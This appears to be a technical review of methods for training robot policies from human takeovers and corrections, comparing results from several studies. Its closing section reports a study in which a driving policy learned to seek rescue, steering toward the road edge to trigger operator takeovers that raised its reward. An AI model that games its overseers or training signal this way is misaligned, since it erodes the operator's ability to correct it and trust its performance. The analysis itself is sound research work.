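Mistakes that never trigger a takeover are probably more damaging, because no window can cover them. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) compared several rules on five simulated tasks, using a diffusion policy that predicts 16 actions at a time. When each method collected its own data, training only on the teacher's corrections gave an average success rate of 87.6%. Adding the policy's own steps lowered the average to 70.0% with IWR and 71.3% with Sirius. When all methods shared one dataset, the averages were 91.6% for corrections only, 79.7%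 for IWR and 80.1% for Sirius. Adding policy steps helped only on a two-arm lifting task with the shared data.

The simulated teacher may account for much of this. It took over only when the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, and it left the robot unmonitored for longer as training went on. Many errors would have passed without a takeover, and a person watching throughout might have stopped more of them. The same study also had a human teacher supervise a real robot as it picked two tomatoes from a plant. On that task, Sirius did slightly better than training on corrections alone. IWR did worst of all the methods and failed all 10 attempts in which the upper tomato was at the back of the plant.

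Success on the strawberry task in *I3L* collapsed when the policy also copied its own steps, which agrees with the simulation results. Class weights are therefore less reliable than the experiments from 2020 and 2022 suggested, at least for policies that predict action chunks. They work only if the operator catches nearly everything that the next policy should not copy.

### Learning from policy steps without copying them

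A learner can also use the policy's steps as evidence about which situations are acceptable, without training the policy to repeat its actions. In Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues turn each part of the recording into a constraint on a value function Q(s, a). In effect, there is a threshold B above which behavior is good enough, and the learner looks for a Q that satisfies three conditions:

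- Where the expert let the policy continue, its action was good enough: Q(s, a) ≥ B.
- Where the policy's behavior made the expert step in, it was not: Q(s, a) < B.
- While the expert was in control, the expert's action h was at least as good as any alternative a′: Q(s, h) ≥ Q(s, a′).

A car in the middle of an empty track can steer in many acceptable ways. The first condition only requires the learner to know that the middle is better than the edge and what to do near the edge, not which way of steering is best. Spencer and colleagues argue that finding the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable situations takes much less feedback than finding the best action everywhere. On a real and a simulated driving task, their learner learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, which is about one minute of driving.

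The method dates from 2020. Mandlekar and colleagues note that it works only when the policy chooses among a fixed set of actions, which makes it hard to apply to a robot arm. It also depends heavily on the human taking over promptly, because if the human takes over late, the first condition labels the start of the mistake as good enough. Zhu and colleagues blamed this for the method's failures on their simulated highway.

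### Weighting a motion by what it achieved

All of these rules judge a step by who was in control and when. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, judge it by whether it brought the task closer to completion. Their method, GR-BC, builds a graph from all the demonstrations and rollouts for a task, including failed ones:

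1. Take every 15th frame of each recording, plus the final frame, as a point in the graph.
2. Connect consecutive points in the same recording. Each connection costs 15, the number of frames between them.
3. Connect points from different recordings if they look alike in all three camera views and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. The less alike they look, the more the connection costs.
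4. Connect the end of every successful recording to a common goal.
5. Search backward from the goal for the cheapest path from each point. Its cost R estimates the number of frames left until success.

A failed rollout has no direct link to the goal, but its points can still reach the goal by connecting to similar moments in recordings that ended successfully. On a task where the robot fits an assembly part into a socket, 98.3% of the points in failed rollouts had a path to the goal with these connections between recordings, and none had one without them.

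The system converts R into progress between 0 and 1, p = 1 − R/R_max, and measures the change Δ over each chunk of 30 frames. The training weight of the chunk is

w = 1 + 0.5 · tanh(20Δ) if Δ > 0.002, and w = 0 otherwise.

The weight is also zero if progress drops by more than 0.03 at any point during the chunk. With R_max = 300, a chunk that shortens the remaining path from 150 frames to 120 has Δ = 0.1 and a weight of 1.48. For a chunk that shortens it only to 144, Δ is 0.02 and the weight is 1.19. A chunk that lengthens the path has a weight of zero. Since every accepted chunk has a weight between about 1 and 1.5, the method works mostly as a filter. On the assembly task, it gave zero weight to a quarter of the chunks.

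The formula's weights don't depend on who was in control, but like Sirius's, they are mostly low just before a takeover. On the assembly task, pre-intervention segments got 42% of the average weight of normal segments. Unlike Sirius, GR-BC can keep the good steps in such a segment and discard bad steps elsewhere, including the operator's. It can also count a deliberate retreat as progress. If every recorded route from a jammed memory stick to success begins by lifting the stick, lifting it shortens the remaining path.

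Li and colleagues ran GR-BC on four real-world tasks involving the assembly part, a graphics card, a memory stick and two small screws. It had a higher final success rate on all four than uniform cloning of all the data, weighting by a learned advantage or weighting by a learned progress model. The table gives success rates for the graphics card with three different VLAs.

| VLA | First policy | Uniform cloning, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | GR-BC, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
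|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0% | 8% / 17% / 63% | 14% / 67% / 92% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 8% / 8% / 14% | 10% / 12% / 35% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 12% / 18% / 55% | 14% / 69% / 93% |

The advantage over uniform cloning is large, but uniform cloning trains the policy on every recorded mistake. The study does not compare its method with Sirius or with training on operator steps only, so a much simpler filter might achieve part of the same gain.

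GR-BC fails when two states look alike but differ physically. A memory stick resting on top of its slot may look almost the same as one partly inserted, and a false connection between them would make a failed push look like progress. The gripper check removes some of these errors. Without it, 15.8% of the connections between recordings joined an open gripper to a closed one. But the cameras cannot measure force, and the shortest path may be a rough one.

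Li and colleagues report that their progress estimate correctly classified all 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts per task, but the graph already contained those rollouts and their outcomes. In a fairer test, with a graph built only from 100 demonstrations of the screw task, the estimate correctly classified 16 of 18 new successes and all 17 new failures. New states will probably be harder to match for cloth, because a crumpled shirt rarely takes the same shape twice.

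### Relabeling the policy's own steps

GR-BC can discard a bad action but can't supply a better one. SeRA, the method that Li and colleagues tested on the tomatoes, keeps the policy's old observations and replaces the actions with those that a later version of the policy would take. The later version has learned from more corrections, so it may respond better to situations that the earlier one handled badly.

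After each round of training, the current policy predicts new actions for the old observations. The system accepts a new action only if at least 10 later versions of the policy are available and their predictions nearly agree. If they disagree at one step of a chunk, the system ignores that step and the rest of the chunk.

Agreement doesn't make a prediction right, so SeRA does not copy the new action exactly. It trains the policy toward a set of acceptable actions around it:

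{a : ‖a − a_new‖ ≤ r · ‖a_new − a_old‖}.

For new labels, r = 1. If a robot lowered its fingers to 12 mm above a shelf and the current policy would lower them to 8 mm, the acceptable set runs from 4 to 12 mm. For human corrections in the simulations, r = 0.1, so if a person had chosen 8 mm, the set would run only from 7.6 to 8.4 mm. The training target is an action the current policy might choose anyway, restricted to this set. Sets from many similar moments overlap, which gradually narrows what the policy can do.

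SeRA also learns from action chunks that a person supplied only in part. The baseline method uses a chunk only if a person supplied all 16 of its actions. A 20-step takeover contains 5 such chunks, and the other 15 chunks that start during the takeover run past its end. A 15-step takeover contains none. When a chunk runs past the end of a takeover, SeRA trains on the human actions in it and ignores any later step that has no accepted label.

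Averaged over the five simulated tasks, SeRA succeeded in 94.7% of attempts when each method collected its own data and 97.0% with the shared dataset. The corrections-only averages were 87.6% and 91.6%. A version that keeps the partial human chunks but does no relabeling reached 91.5% and 94.8%, so keeping those chunks accounts for a little over half of the gain.

The safeguards matter more than the relabeling, and relabeling without one of them could do much worse than not relabeling. On a three-piece assembly task with the shared data, SeRA succeeded in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 97.1% when relabeling was left out. The rate fell to 9.5% without the agreement check, and to 36.3% with sets so small that the policy had to copy the new labels almost exactly.

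On the real tomato task, all methods had the same human data and 14 hours of training. SeRA succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, the version without relabeling in 60%, and corrections alone in 40%. The first two differ by four trials, which could easily be due to chance.

SeRA is weakest on mistakes that nobody has ever corrected. Every later version of the policy may repeat the same wrong action, so the new label nearly equals the old action. The radius of the set then shrinks toward zero, and SeRA trains the policy to repeat the mistake almost exactly.

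### Generating more corrections from a few

If corrections are scarce, a team can also generate synthetic ones from them. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) expanded 10 human interventions into 1,000 synthetic ones for robots with faulty perception. In one task, the robot has to place a nut on a peg, but its estimate of the peg's position is wrong by up to 4 cm in each direction. The robot lowers the nut in the wrong place, and the person moves the nut to the real peg.

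To generate a new correction, the system moves the peg in a simulator and gives the policy a new position error. The policy runs until it makes a mistake, which the system detects from contact. The system picks one of the human recoveries at random and shifts it so that the gripper moves relative to the peg as it did in the original recovery. The simulated robot moves to the start of this motion and replays it. If the task succeeds, the system adds the recovery to the training data and discards the mistake before it.

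The first policy in the table learned from 1,000 demonstrations made with correct position estimates. Hoque and colleagues added the interventions to these demonstrations. The policy in the fourth row learned instead from a separate set of demonstrations, made under the test conditions with position errors. The figures are success rates over 50 simulated trials for the best version of each policy during training.

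| Training data | Nut on peg | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 demonstrations | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Original demonstrations and 10 human interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| The same, with the interventions sampled as often as all the demonstrations | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| Separate set of 1,000 synthetic demonstrations from 10 human ones | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| Original demonstrations and 1,000 synthetic interventions with only the 10 recorded mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
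| Original demonstrations and 1,000 synthetic interventions with new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

The third row uses IWR's balancing, which fills half of every training batch with interventions. With only ten interventions, each one is sampled about 100 times as often as each demonstration, and Hoque and colleagues found that the policy overfitted to the interventions. The last two rows show the benefit of running the policy in each new scene, because the corrections then cover mistakes it makes there.

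A synthetic intervention is less useful than a human one. On the assembly task, 100 synthetic interventions gave a success rate of 24%, compared with 46% for 100 human ones. But the success rate rose to 70% with 1,000 synthetic interventions and 88% with 5,000, all generated from the same 10 human interventions. Collecting those 10 took 3.6 minutes, while collecting the 100 human interventions took 29.9 minutes.

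The main results also depend on the robot learning the object's true position at first contact. When the robot got only a rough cue from that contact, success fell to 90% on the nut task and 66% on the assembly task. In a separate block-grasping task, a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on a real robot.

IntervenGen requires a task with a known sequence of steps, each involving a particular rigid object whose position the system can measure while it generates data. If a peg has moved 5 cm to the left, the system can reuse an old recovery by shifting it 5 cm to the left. This doesn't work for a shirt that has bunched up differently, because the new shape requires a different recovery.

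## Reinforcement learning from interventions

Weighting, relabeling and synthetic corrections all give the policy better actions to copy, but a policy that copies an operator perfectly is still no faster or more skilled than the operator. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators' corrections are often poor, and the policy can learn the wrong lesson even from a competent correction. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of learning not to get that close.

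Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for results rather than for copying the operator, so the policy can learn a motion that works better than any the operator demonstrated. But someone has to define the reward and judge the outcomes, and the robot needs time to practice.

### Value and advantage

Reward often comes only at the end of an attempt, so the learner has to work out which earlier steps led to it. A value function V(s) helps by estimating how much reward the robot will collect from state s onward if it behaves as usual. Suppose the robot with the memory stick loses one point per step until it succeeds. If it usually needs another 200 steps from its current state, the value of that state is −200.

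The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior in the same state. Over the next N steps, the learner can estimate it as

A = reward during the N steps + V(state after them) − V(current state).

If the robot spends 50 steps lining up the stick and then usually needs 100 more, the advantage is −50 − 100 + 200 = +50, because it has saved 50 steps. If the stick instead jams after 50 steps and the robot usually needs 220 more, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 200 = −70. Both stretches could occur in the same successful rollout, so the advantage can distinguish good steps from bad ones that share the same outcome. The calculation is the same whether the policy or the operator was in control.

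### A takeover as a penalty

RLIF needs no reward for the task. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The system stores all steps and trains an off-policy learner on them, which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. Res-HIL uses a milder version of this idea, with small penalties before a takeover.

The value function spreads the penalty to earlier states. If the learner discounts future reward by 1% per step and a takeover is certain to follow, a state 20 steps before the penalized step has a value of −0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.82. The policy learns to prefer actions that avoid a takeover. The penalty therefore reaches mistakes that a fixed 15-step window would miss, but it also falls on harmless steps until the learner has seen other rollouts in which no takeover follows them.

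Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. They drop the assumption of an optimal expert, on which HACO, an earlier driving method, relies. They assume instead that a takeover is more likely when the policy's action is bad. In their simulations, the operator takes over with probability β if

Q_ref(s, h) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Here h is the operator's action, Q_ref represents the operator's judgment of how good an action is, δ is the margin the operator tolerates, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. The judgment can be much better than the actions, as with a passenger who cannot drive but knows when the driver is going too fast.

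In their theory, the bound on the shortfall of a policy trained with DAgger includes the gap between the best possible policy and the operator's actions. The bound for RLIF replaces this gap with the smaller of two, the same gap or the one between the best possible policy and the policy behind the operator's judgment. An operator who judges well can therefore, in principle, train a policy that outperforms the operator.

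The table gives scores on three simulated tasks, where a reference expert scores 100. Each cell lists the results with a good, a mediocre and a poor operator.

| Task | Operator's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 90 / 40 / 10 | 73 / 60 / 29 | 88 / 81 / 64 |
| Walking on two legs | 110 / 70 / 20 | 54 / 45 / 12 | 109 / 100 / 103 |
| Hopping | 110 / 40 / 15 | 80 / 41 / 25 | 109 / 108 / 108 |

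The operator's skill hardly affected RLIF's scores on walking and hopping, but the timing of takeovers did. When the operators took over at random moments, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35 on the pen task, from 104 to 67 on walking and from 109 to 91 on hopping. HG-DAgger, which copies the operator's actions, caught up with RLIF when a good operator supplied enough of them. When the good walking operator took over at random with a probability of 85%, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

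These 2023 results came from simulated operators that based their judgments on trained value functions, and the final policies were worse when those functions were less accurate. Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a real person and a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the robot inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in every attempt, and after seven rounds it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

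People probably satisfy the assumption only loosely. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people reacted more to lost progress than to single bad actions. The penalty would then be assigned to an ordinary step, and identifying the real mistake would depend on the value function. A robot that stands still also gets the highest possible reward, 0, unless the operator takes over when nothing is happening.

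### Corrections as extra experience

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reward the robot for the task itself and use corrections as additional experience. Their system, HIL-SERL, has two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects data from the robot's practice. The policy's own steps go only into the practice store, while the operator's steps go into both. Each training batch draws equally from both stores.

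This makes corrections count for more. Suppose there are 2,500 demonstration steps, 500 operator steps and 20,000 practice steps, including the operator's. Each operator step then appears nearly eight times as often in training as an ordinary policy step. IWR balances its batches in a similar way, but it copies the actions it samples. HIL-SERL uses them to train a value function Q(s, a) toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

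the same form of target as Q-OIL's task value, where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state s′. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high Q. If the operator's correction was clumsy, nothing forces the policy to repeat it.

The reward comes from a classifier that predicts from camera images whether the task is complete. To train it, an operator typically collects about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which takes about five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, and the team adds examples where it makes errors.

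The table compares HIL-SERL with behavior cloning on the same amount of human data. The averages cover all the tasks, including those not listed.

| Task | Training time | Success, cloning / HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, cloning / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 h | 29% / 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 h | 95% / 100% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% / 100% | 8.9 / 2.4 |
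| Car dashboard assembly | 2 h | 41% / 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Timing belt assembly | 6 h | 2% / 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Average | | 49.7% / 100% | 9.6 / 5.4 |

The gain in speed is the clearest sign that the policy did more than copy the operator. Because future reward is discounted, a quick success is worth more than a slow one, so training favors policies that drop the operator's pauses and detours. However, the cloned policies had the same human data but not the hours of practice, so the comparison does not control for robot time.

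Luo and colleagues consider corrections crucial for the harder tasks, but their robot learned one task without them. The task was to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, and correcting such a fast motion would have been impractical, so the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts. Its success rate was 100%, compared with 8% for behavior cloning.

How the operator intervenes still affects learning. Luo and colleagues report that the robot learns faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore. They warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the learner then overestimates the value of the states that preceded them, especially early in training, and this can make training unstable.

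Later experiments on other tasks have not reproduced HIL-SERL's perfect scores. When Lin and colleagues ran it on towel folding in 2026, it reached 75%, and the operator controlled 77% of the training steps. In the Res-HIL experiments, HIL-SERL learned neither of the cable tasks.

### Corrections as actions marked good

HIL-SERL trains a fairly small policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are difficult to apply to VLAs that generate actions by denoising, because the algorithms need the probability of each action and these models do not readily provide it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, avoid the problem by turning the reward into a text label. Their method, RECAP, was developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and works as follows:

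1. Train a value function and then a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune both on demonstrations of the target task. The policy trains with every demonstration marked as good.
3. Let the robot attempt the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task so far. Each step costs 1 point, and a failure costs a large extra penalty at the end. In a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left.
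5. Estimate the advantage of each action over the next 50 steps, or one second. Mark the action as positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold. The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the new rollout data counts as positive.
6. Mark every correction by an operator as positive, whatever its estimated advantage.
7. Train the policy to predict all the recorded actions, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its text input. Leave this label out 30% of the time.
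8. Run the new policy with the positive label and return to step 3.

This technique is called advantage conditioning. The policy learns both good and bad behavior, and the positive label selects the good behavior. Suppose a robot has grasped shirts by the collar and by the sleeve equally often, and 60% of the collar grasps but only 20% of the sleeve grasps are labeled positive. Collar grasps then make up 75% of the positive examples, so the policy chooses the collar 75% of the time with the positive label, compared with 50% without a label.

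Because some training examples have no label, the policy also learns how often each action occurs overall. The system can use the difference to strengthen the preference:

π_new(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β.

With β = 1, this is the policy with the positive label. With β = 2, the share of collar grasps rises to 90%. Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1 because high values can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

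Marking all corrections as positive makes sense if operators always correct well, a condition Amin and colleagues state. They add that takeovers disrupt the task, vary in quality even among experts, and cannot improve subtle aspects of performance such as overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have discovered alone, and the robot's own attempts then refine the details.

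Each round restarts the policy and the value function from the versions pre-trained in step 1. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift, where small unwanted changes build up across rounds. They add that continuing from the latest versions might also work.

### What RECAP achieved

The team measured throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, because it captures both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policy with the policy from step 2, which was fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

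| Task | Time limit | Attempts alone / with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 / 0 in each of two rounds | Up by about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 500 s | 450 / 287 | More than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 / 429 | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 / 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |

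For varied laundry, the policy trained on 11 types of item and was tested on one of the hardest, a button-up shirt. The failure rate roughly halved on this task and on espresso. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The final policy also beat π0.5 and an ordinary supervised version of the newer π0.6. However, throughput on boxes fell after the first round before rising in the second.

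Amin and colleagues also compared advantage conditioning with two other ways of training on the same data, using the T-shirts and shorts task. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies actions but gives little weight to those with a low advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower policy than advantage conditioning. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed stable only when the team tightly limited each update, and it performed worse than advantage conditioning.

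No experiment isolates the effect of the corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, the team used none, because the policy was already nearly as fast as the operators and people found it hard to improve on. The gain on that task shows that outcome labels and the robot's own attempts can be enough to improve a policy. On the other three tasks, the team combined corrections with hundreds of autonomous attempts and did not train a version without the corrections.

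A test of folding a single orange T-shirt comes close to answering the question. The shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of RECAP, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The question remains open because, according to the main text, this test used no intervention data, while the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for it.

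### Trusting some corrections more than others

The forced positive label treats every part of a correction as equally good. An operator inserting a plug may position it the same way every time but vary the wrist angle. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies on a correction only in the action dimensions where people are consistent.

BEE keeps a fine-tuned VLA fixed and trains a residual policy on top of it. A separate network, the correction model, looks at the situation and at the VLA's proposed action and predicts how a person would correct it. For each dimension i of the action, it gives an expected corrected value â_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The residual policy seeks a high estimated value while staying near the VLA's proposal, subject to the constraint

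(1/D) · Σ ((a_i − â_i) / σ_i)² ≤ ε,

where a is the policy's action, D is the number of dimensions and ε is a fixed limit. If the policy deviates from the predicted correction by 0.2 in a joint with σ = 0.2, that joint adds 1 to the sum. The same deviation in a joint with σ = 0.6 adds only 0.11. The example is realistic, because the actual spread of corrections differed by about a factor of three between the joints of the robot's arm.

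The table gives success rates over 60 trials and, for the two methods that involve people, the share of training steps under human control. DSRL adapts the VLA by searching for better noise inputs and uses no corrections. RLT learns from corrections but does not distinguish between dimensions.

| Task | Fine-tuned VLA | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT / BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% / 12.2% |
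| Hanging up a snack bag | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% / 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% / 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% / 27.4% |

Each method had only 90 episodes per real task, which favors methods that learn quickly. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data. The charger and cloth results cover only the final, most precise phase of each task.

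To test whether the separate dimensions mattered, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a single measure of distance for the whole action. This variant did as well as BEE on the charger but much worse on the snack bag, where the original VLA always failed. A correction model that was not given the VLA's proposal did even worse on the snack bag. These results support the central idea. However, if an operator makes the same mistake every time, the correction model will predict it with confidence and BEE will hold the policy close to it.

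DAgger, which trains the policy to imitate the operator, started from the same VLA and lowered its success rate on the charger task from 90.0% to 63.3%. HIL-SERL scored 0% on the snack bag and bowl tasks, even though the operator was in control for over 90% of training. However, it had to learn its policy from scratch, and 90 episodes were probably far too few for tasks that last up to a minute.

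### Corrections from a hesitant operator

Humanoid robots are much harder to correct well. *ROVE* (2026) describes one at XPENG Robotics with two dexterous hands and actions made up of 50 numbers. Before a takeover, the robot pauses while an operator in a motion-capture suit and headset tries to match its pose, but the match is never exact. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling a hand back or continuing an already failing motion.

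The team calls this opening part of a takeover the adaptation stage and treats it as part of the failure. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and another −500 at the end of the adaptation stage. If the operator then needs 200 steps to finish the task, the recovery starts with a value of about −200, while the adaptation stage before it has a value of about −700 or lower.

States near a failure often lead to both good and bad recoveries, and averaging them would hide how good a recovery can be. The value function is therefore trained to give more weight to outcomes better than its current estimate. The squared error is multiplied by τ when the outcome is better than the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is worse. If outcomes of −200 and −700 are equally common, ordinary training gives a value of −450, while τ = 0.9 gives −250. An action then has to lead toward one of the better recoveries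 to have a positive advantage.

The policy learns through advantage conditioning, as in RECAP, but operator steps are not automatically labeled positive. Only action chunks in roughly the top 30% by advantage get a positive label. The value function estimates value from states alone, without actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands.

Over three rounds, ROVE raised success from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of corrections, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations. Its policy often hesitated, apparently because it had copied the operators' hesitation. ROVE had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that marked everything after the adaptation stage as positive. The two methods also trained their value functions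 differently, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. ROVE improved every round even though it continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting as RECAP does, so restarting may not be essential over a few rounds.

The evidence for where to put the penalty is limited. Moving it to the start of the takeover gave 50% success on the whiteboard task, compared with 80% for the standard method. But that test also used a longer lookahead to calculate the advantage, which alone lowered success to 65%, so the penalty's placement may explain only the remaining difference of 3 trials out of 20.

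### When reward is worth the cost

The benefit of using reward is clearest when the operator can recognize a failure but cannot correct it well, as with the humanoid and the weak operators in RLIF. Reward also helps when the robot could work faster than the person controlling it. If operators can fix the problem smoothly and speed matters less, copying the operator may be enough, as the folding policy at Midea suggests.

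Labeling is the most visible burden. RLIF needs no labels beyond the takeovers, HIL-SERL needs a new classifier for each task, and RECAP needs a person to judge every attempt. For most tasks in BEE, the operator pressed a button when the robot had finished. Deciding what counts as success is harder. A loose definition can reward shortcuts. In the Res-HIL experiments, for example, HIL-SERL forced the lid through the opening. A policy that copies careful operators is less likely to find such shortcuts.

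The scene also has to be reset after each attempt. A scripted motion can do this for a card in a slot, but a person has to crumple the next shirt or clean up spilled coffee. RECAP still relies on people for resets, labels and corrections.

These methods differ most in how much robot time they need. HIL-SERL needed one to six hours for short tasks, and BEE needed only 90 episodes because it adjusted a VLA that had already learned from hundreds of demonstrations. The two rounds of box assembly in RECAP took 1,920 attempts. If each lasted the full 600 seconds, they would total 320 hours, split among three robots. Larger fleets can collect attempts faster, as in Learning While Deploying.

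Automation can reduce the operator's share of the work. UniIntervene, an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' method, detects a sustained drop in estimated value and starts a learned recovery. In their tests, it matched HIL-SERL's average success rate on the same five tasks, with people in control for only 19% of training steps.

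## How a policy can come to depend on being rescued

A robot can do well in training with an operator beside it and then fail when it works alone. Sometimes this happens because training rewarded the policy for being rescued, so it learned to get into situations where the operator would step in. A policy may also have copied the mistakes that came just before takeovers, which may have contributed to the problems on the strawberry task in *I3L*. Or the policy may have no new fault, and the success rate from training included the operator's work, as it did with Sirius.

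These problems need different remedies. Removing the pre-intervention segment from the data stops a policy from copying the mistakes in it, and testing without the operator gives an accurate success rate. A policy that seeks rescue has a problem called dependence on rescue. It does well with an operator and worse alone because training credited it for outcomes that the operator produced, so the remedy is to change how training assigns credit.

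### An invented example

Suppose a car must reach the end of a narrow road, and its policy can choose between two plans. The numbers are made up.

| Plan | Success with an operator | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 80% | 80% |
| Head for the edge of the road | 98% | 0% |

Careful driving sometimes fails too suddenly for the operator to help. Heading for the edge always triggers a takeover, and the operator nearly always finishes the drive. A learner that credits the policy with the joint outcome scores careful driving at 0.80 and heading for the edge at 0.98, so it learns to head for the edge. Subtracting a penalty c for each takeover lowers that second score to 0.98 − c, so careful driving scores higher once c exceeds 0.18.

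Heading for the edge scores 0.98 only if an operator supervises every drive. If an operator supervises only some drives, heading for the edge scores 0.98 times the share supervised, and careful driving scores higher once that share falls below about 82%. The incentive also disappears once the policy can succeed more than 98% of the time by driving carefully.

The same preference can develop without a reward function. Suppose a team clones every step of the successful drives and discards the failures. If the policy starts by choosing each plan equally often, 80 of every 100 careful drives and 98 of every 100 edge drives succeed, so edge drives make up 55% of the training data. If each new policy chooses plans in the proportions found in its training data and the operator keeps rescuing it, the edge plan's share reaches about 88% after ten rounds. Excluding the steps before each takeover prevents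 this if the excluded steps cover the whole approach to the edge.

The growth in mistakes over rounds helps to distinguish the two faults. A policy that only copies mistakes should make them about as often as they occur in its data, while a policy that training has rewarded for being rescued should make them increasingly often.

### HACO

The best-known evidence that a policy can learn to seek rescue comes from simulated driving. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced HACO, a method that gives the policy no reward for driving well. The policy learns from a person who can take over at any time, and from its own driving in between. It maximizes

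Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a),

averaged over recorded states. Q is a value function that stands in for the missing reward. At each step of a takeover, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the policy wanted to take, and further updates pass these values back to earlier steps. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, which encourages the car to explore wherever the person allows it. Q_int estimates the cost of future takeovers.

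The cost of a takeover depends on how much the policy's action a differs from the person's action h:

C = 1 − (a · h) / (‖a‖ ‖h‖).

The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction, 2 if they point in opposite directions, and 1 if, for example, the policy only accelerates and the person only steers. It applies only to the first step of each takeover. The formula ignores the size of an action, so it treats gentle braking and an emergency stop the same.

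Li and colleagues chose a graded cost because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the policy may already be steering back toward the road, and a fixed cost would penalize this correct action. Limiting the cost to one step still assumes that this step is informative about the mistake. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow a stretch of stalled or lost progress, so the first step of the takeover may be no worse than the steps before it.

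The car had to reach a destination in the MetaDrive simulator while avoiding other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. The policy controlled steering, acceleration and braking. It observed the car's state, directions to the destination and 240 distance measurements of its surroundings. A person sat with their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. The policy trained on 50 road scenes and was tested on 50 others, which it drove without the person. The table compares HACO with some of the other methods. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received a reward for driving well and a penalty for crashes.

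| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| Behavior cloning | 36,000 | none (recorded data) | 1% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |

HACO trained for about 50 minutes, and the person controlled about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps. The person's share of the steps fell during training. In a second simulator, CARLA, HACO succeeded in 35% of drives in an unfamiliar town after 8,000 training steps. PPO needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate.

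Li and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and tested each resulting policy without the person.

| Version | Average test reward | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 349 | 83% |
| Person takes over less often and for longer | 220 | 40% |
| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0% |
| No term for takeover costs | 85 | 0% |

Without the takeover term, the car drove straight toward the edge of the road. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to exploit the person by seeking takeovers, because each one raised the values it was maximizing. With the fixed cost, the car avoided takeovers by staying where it started.

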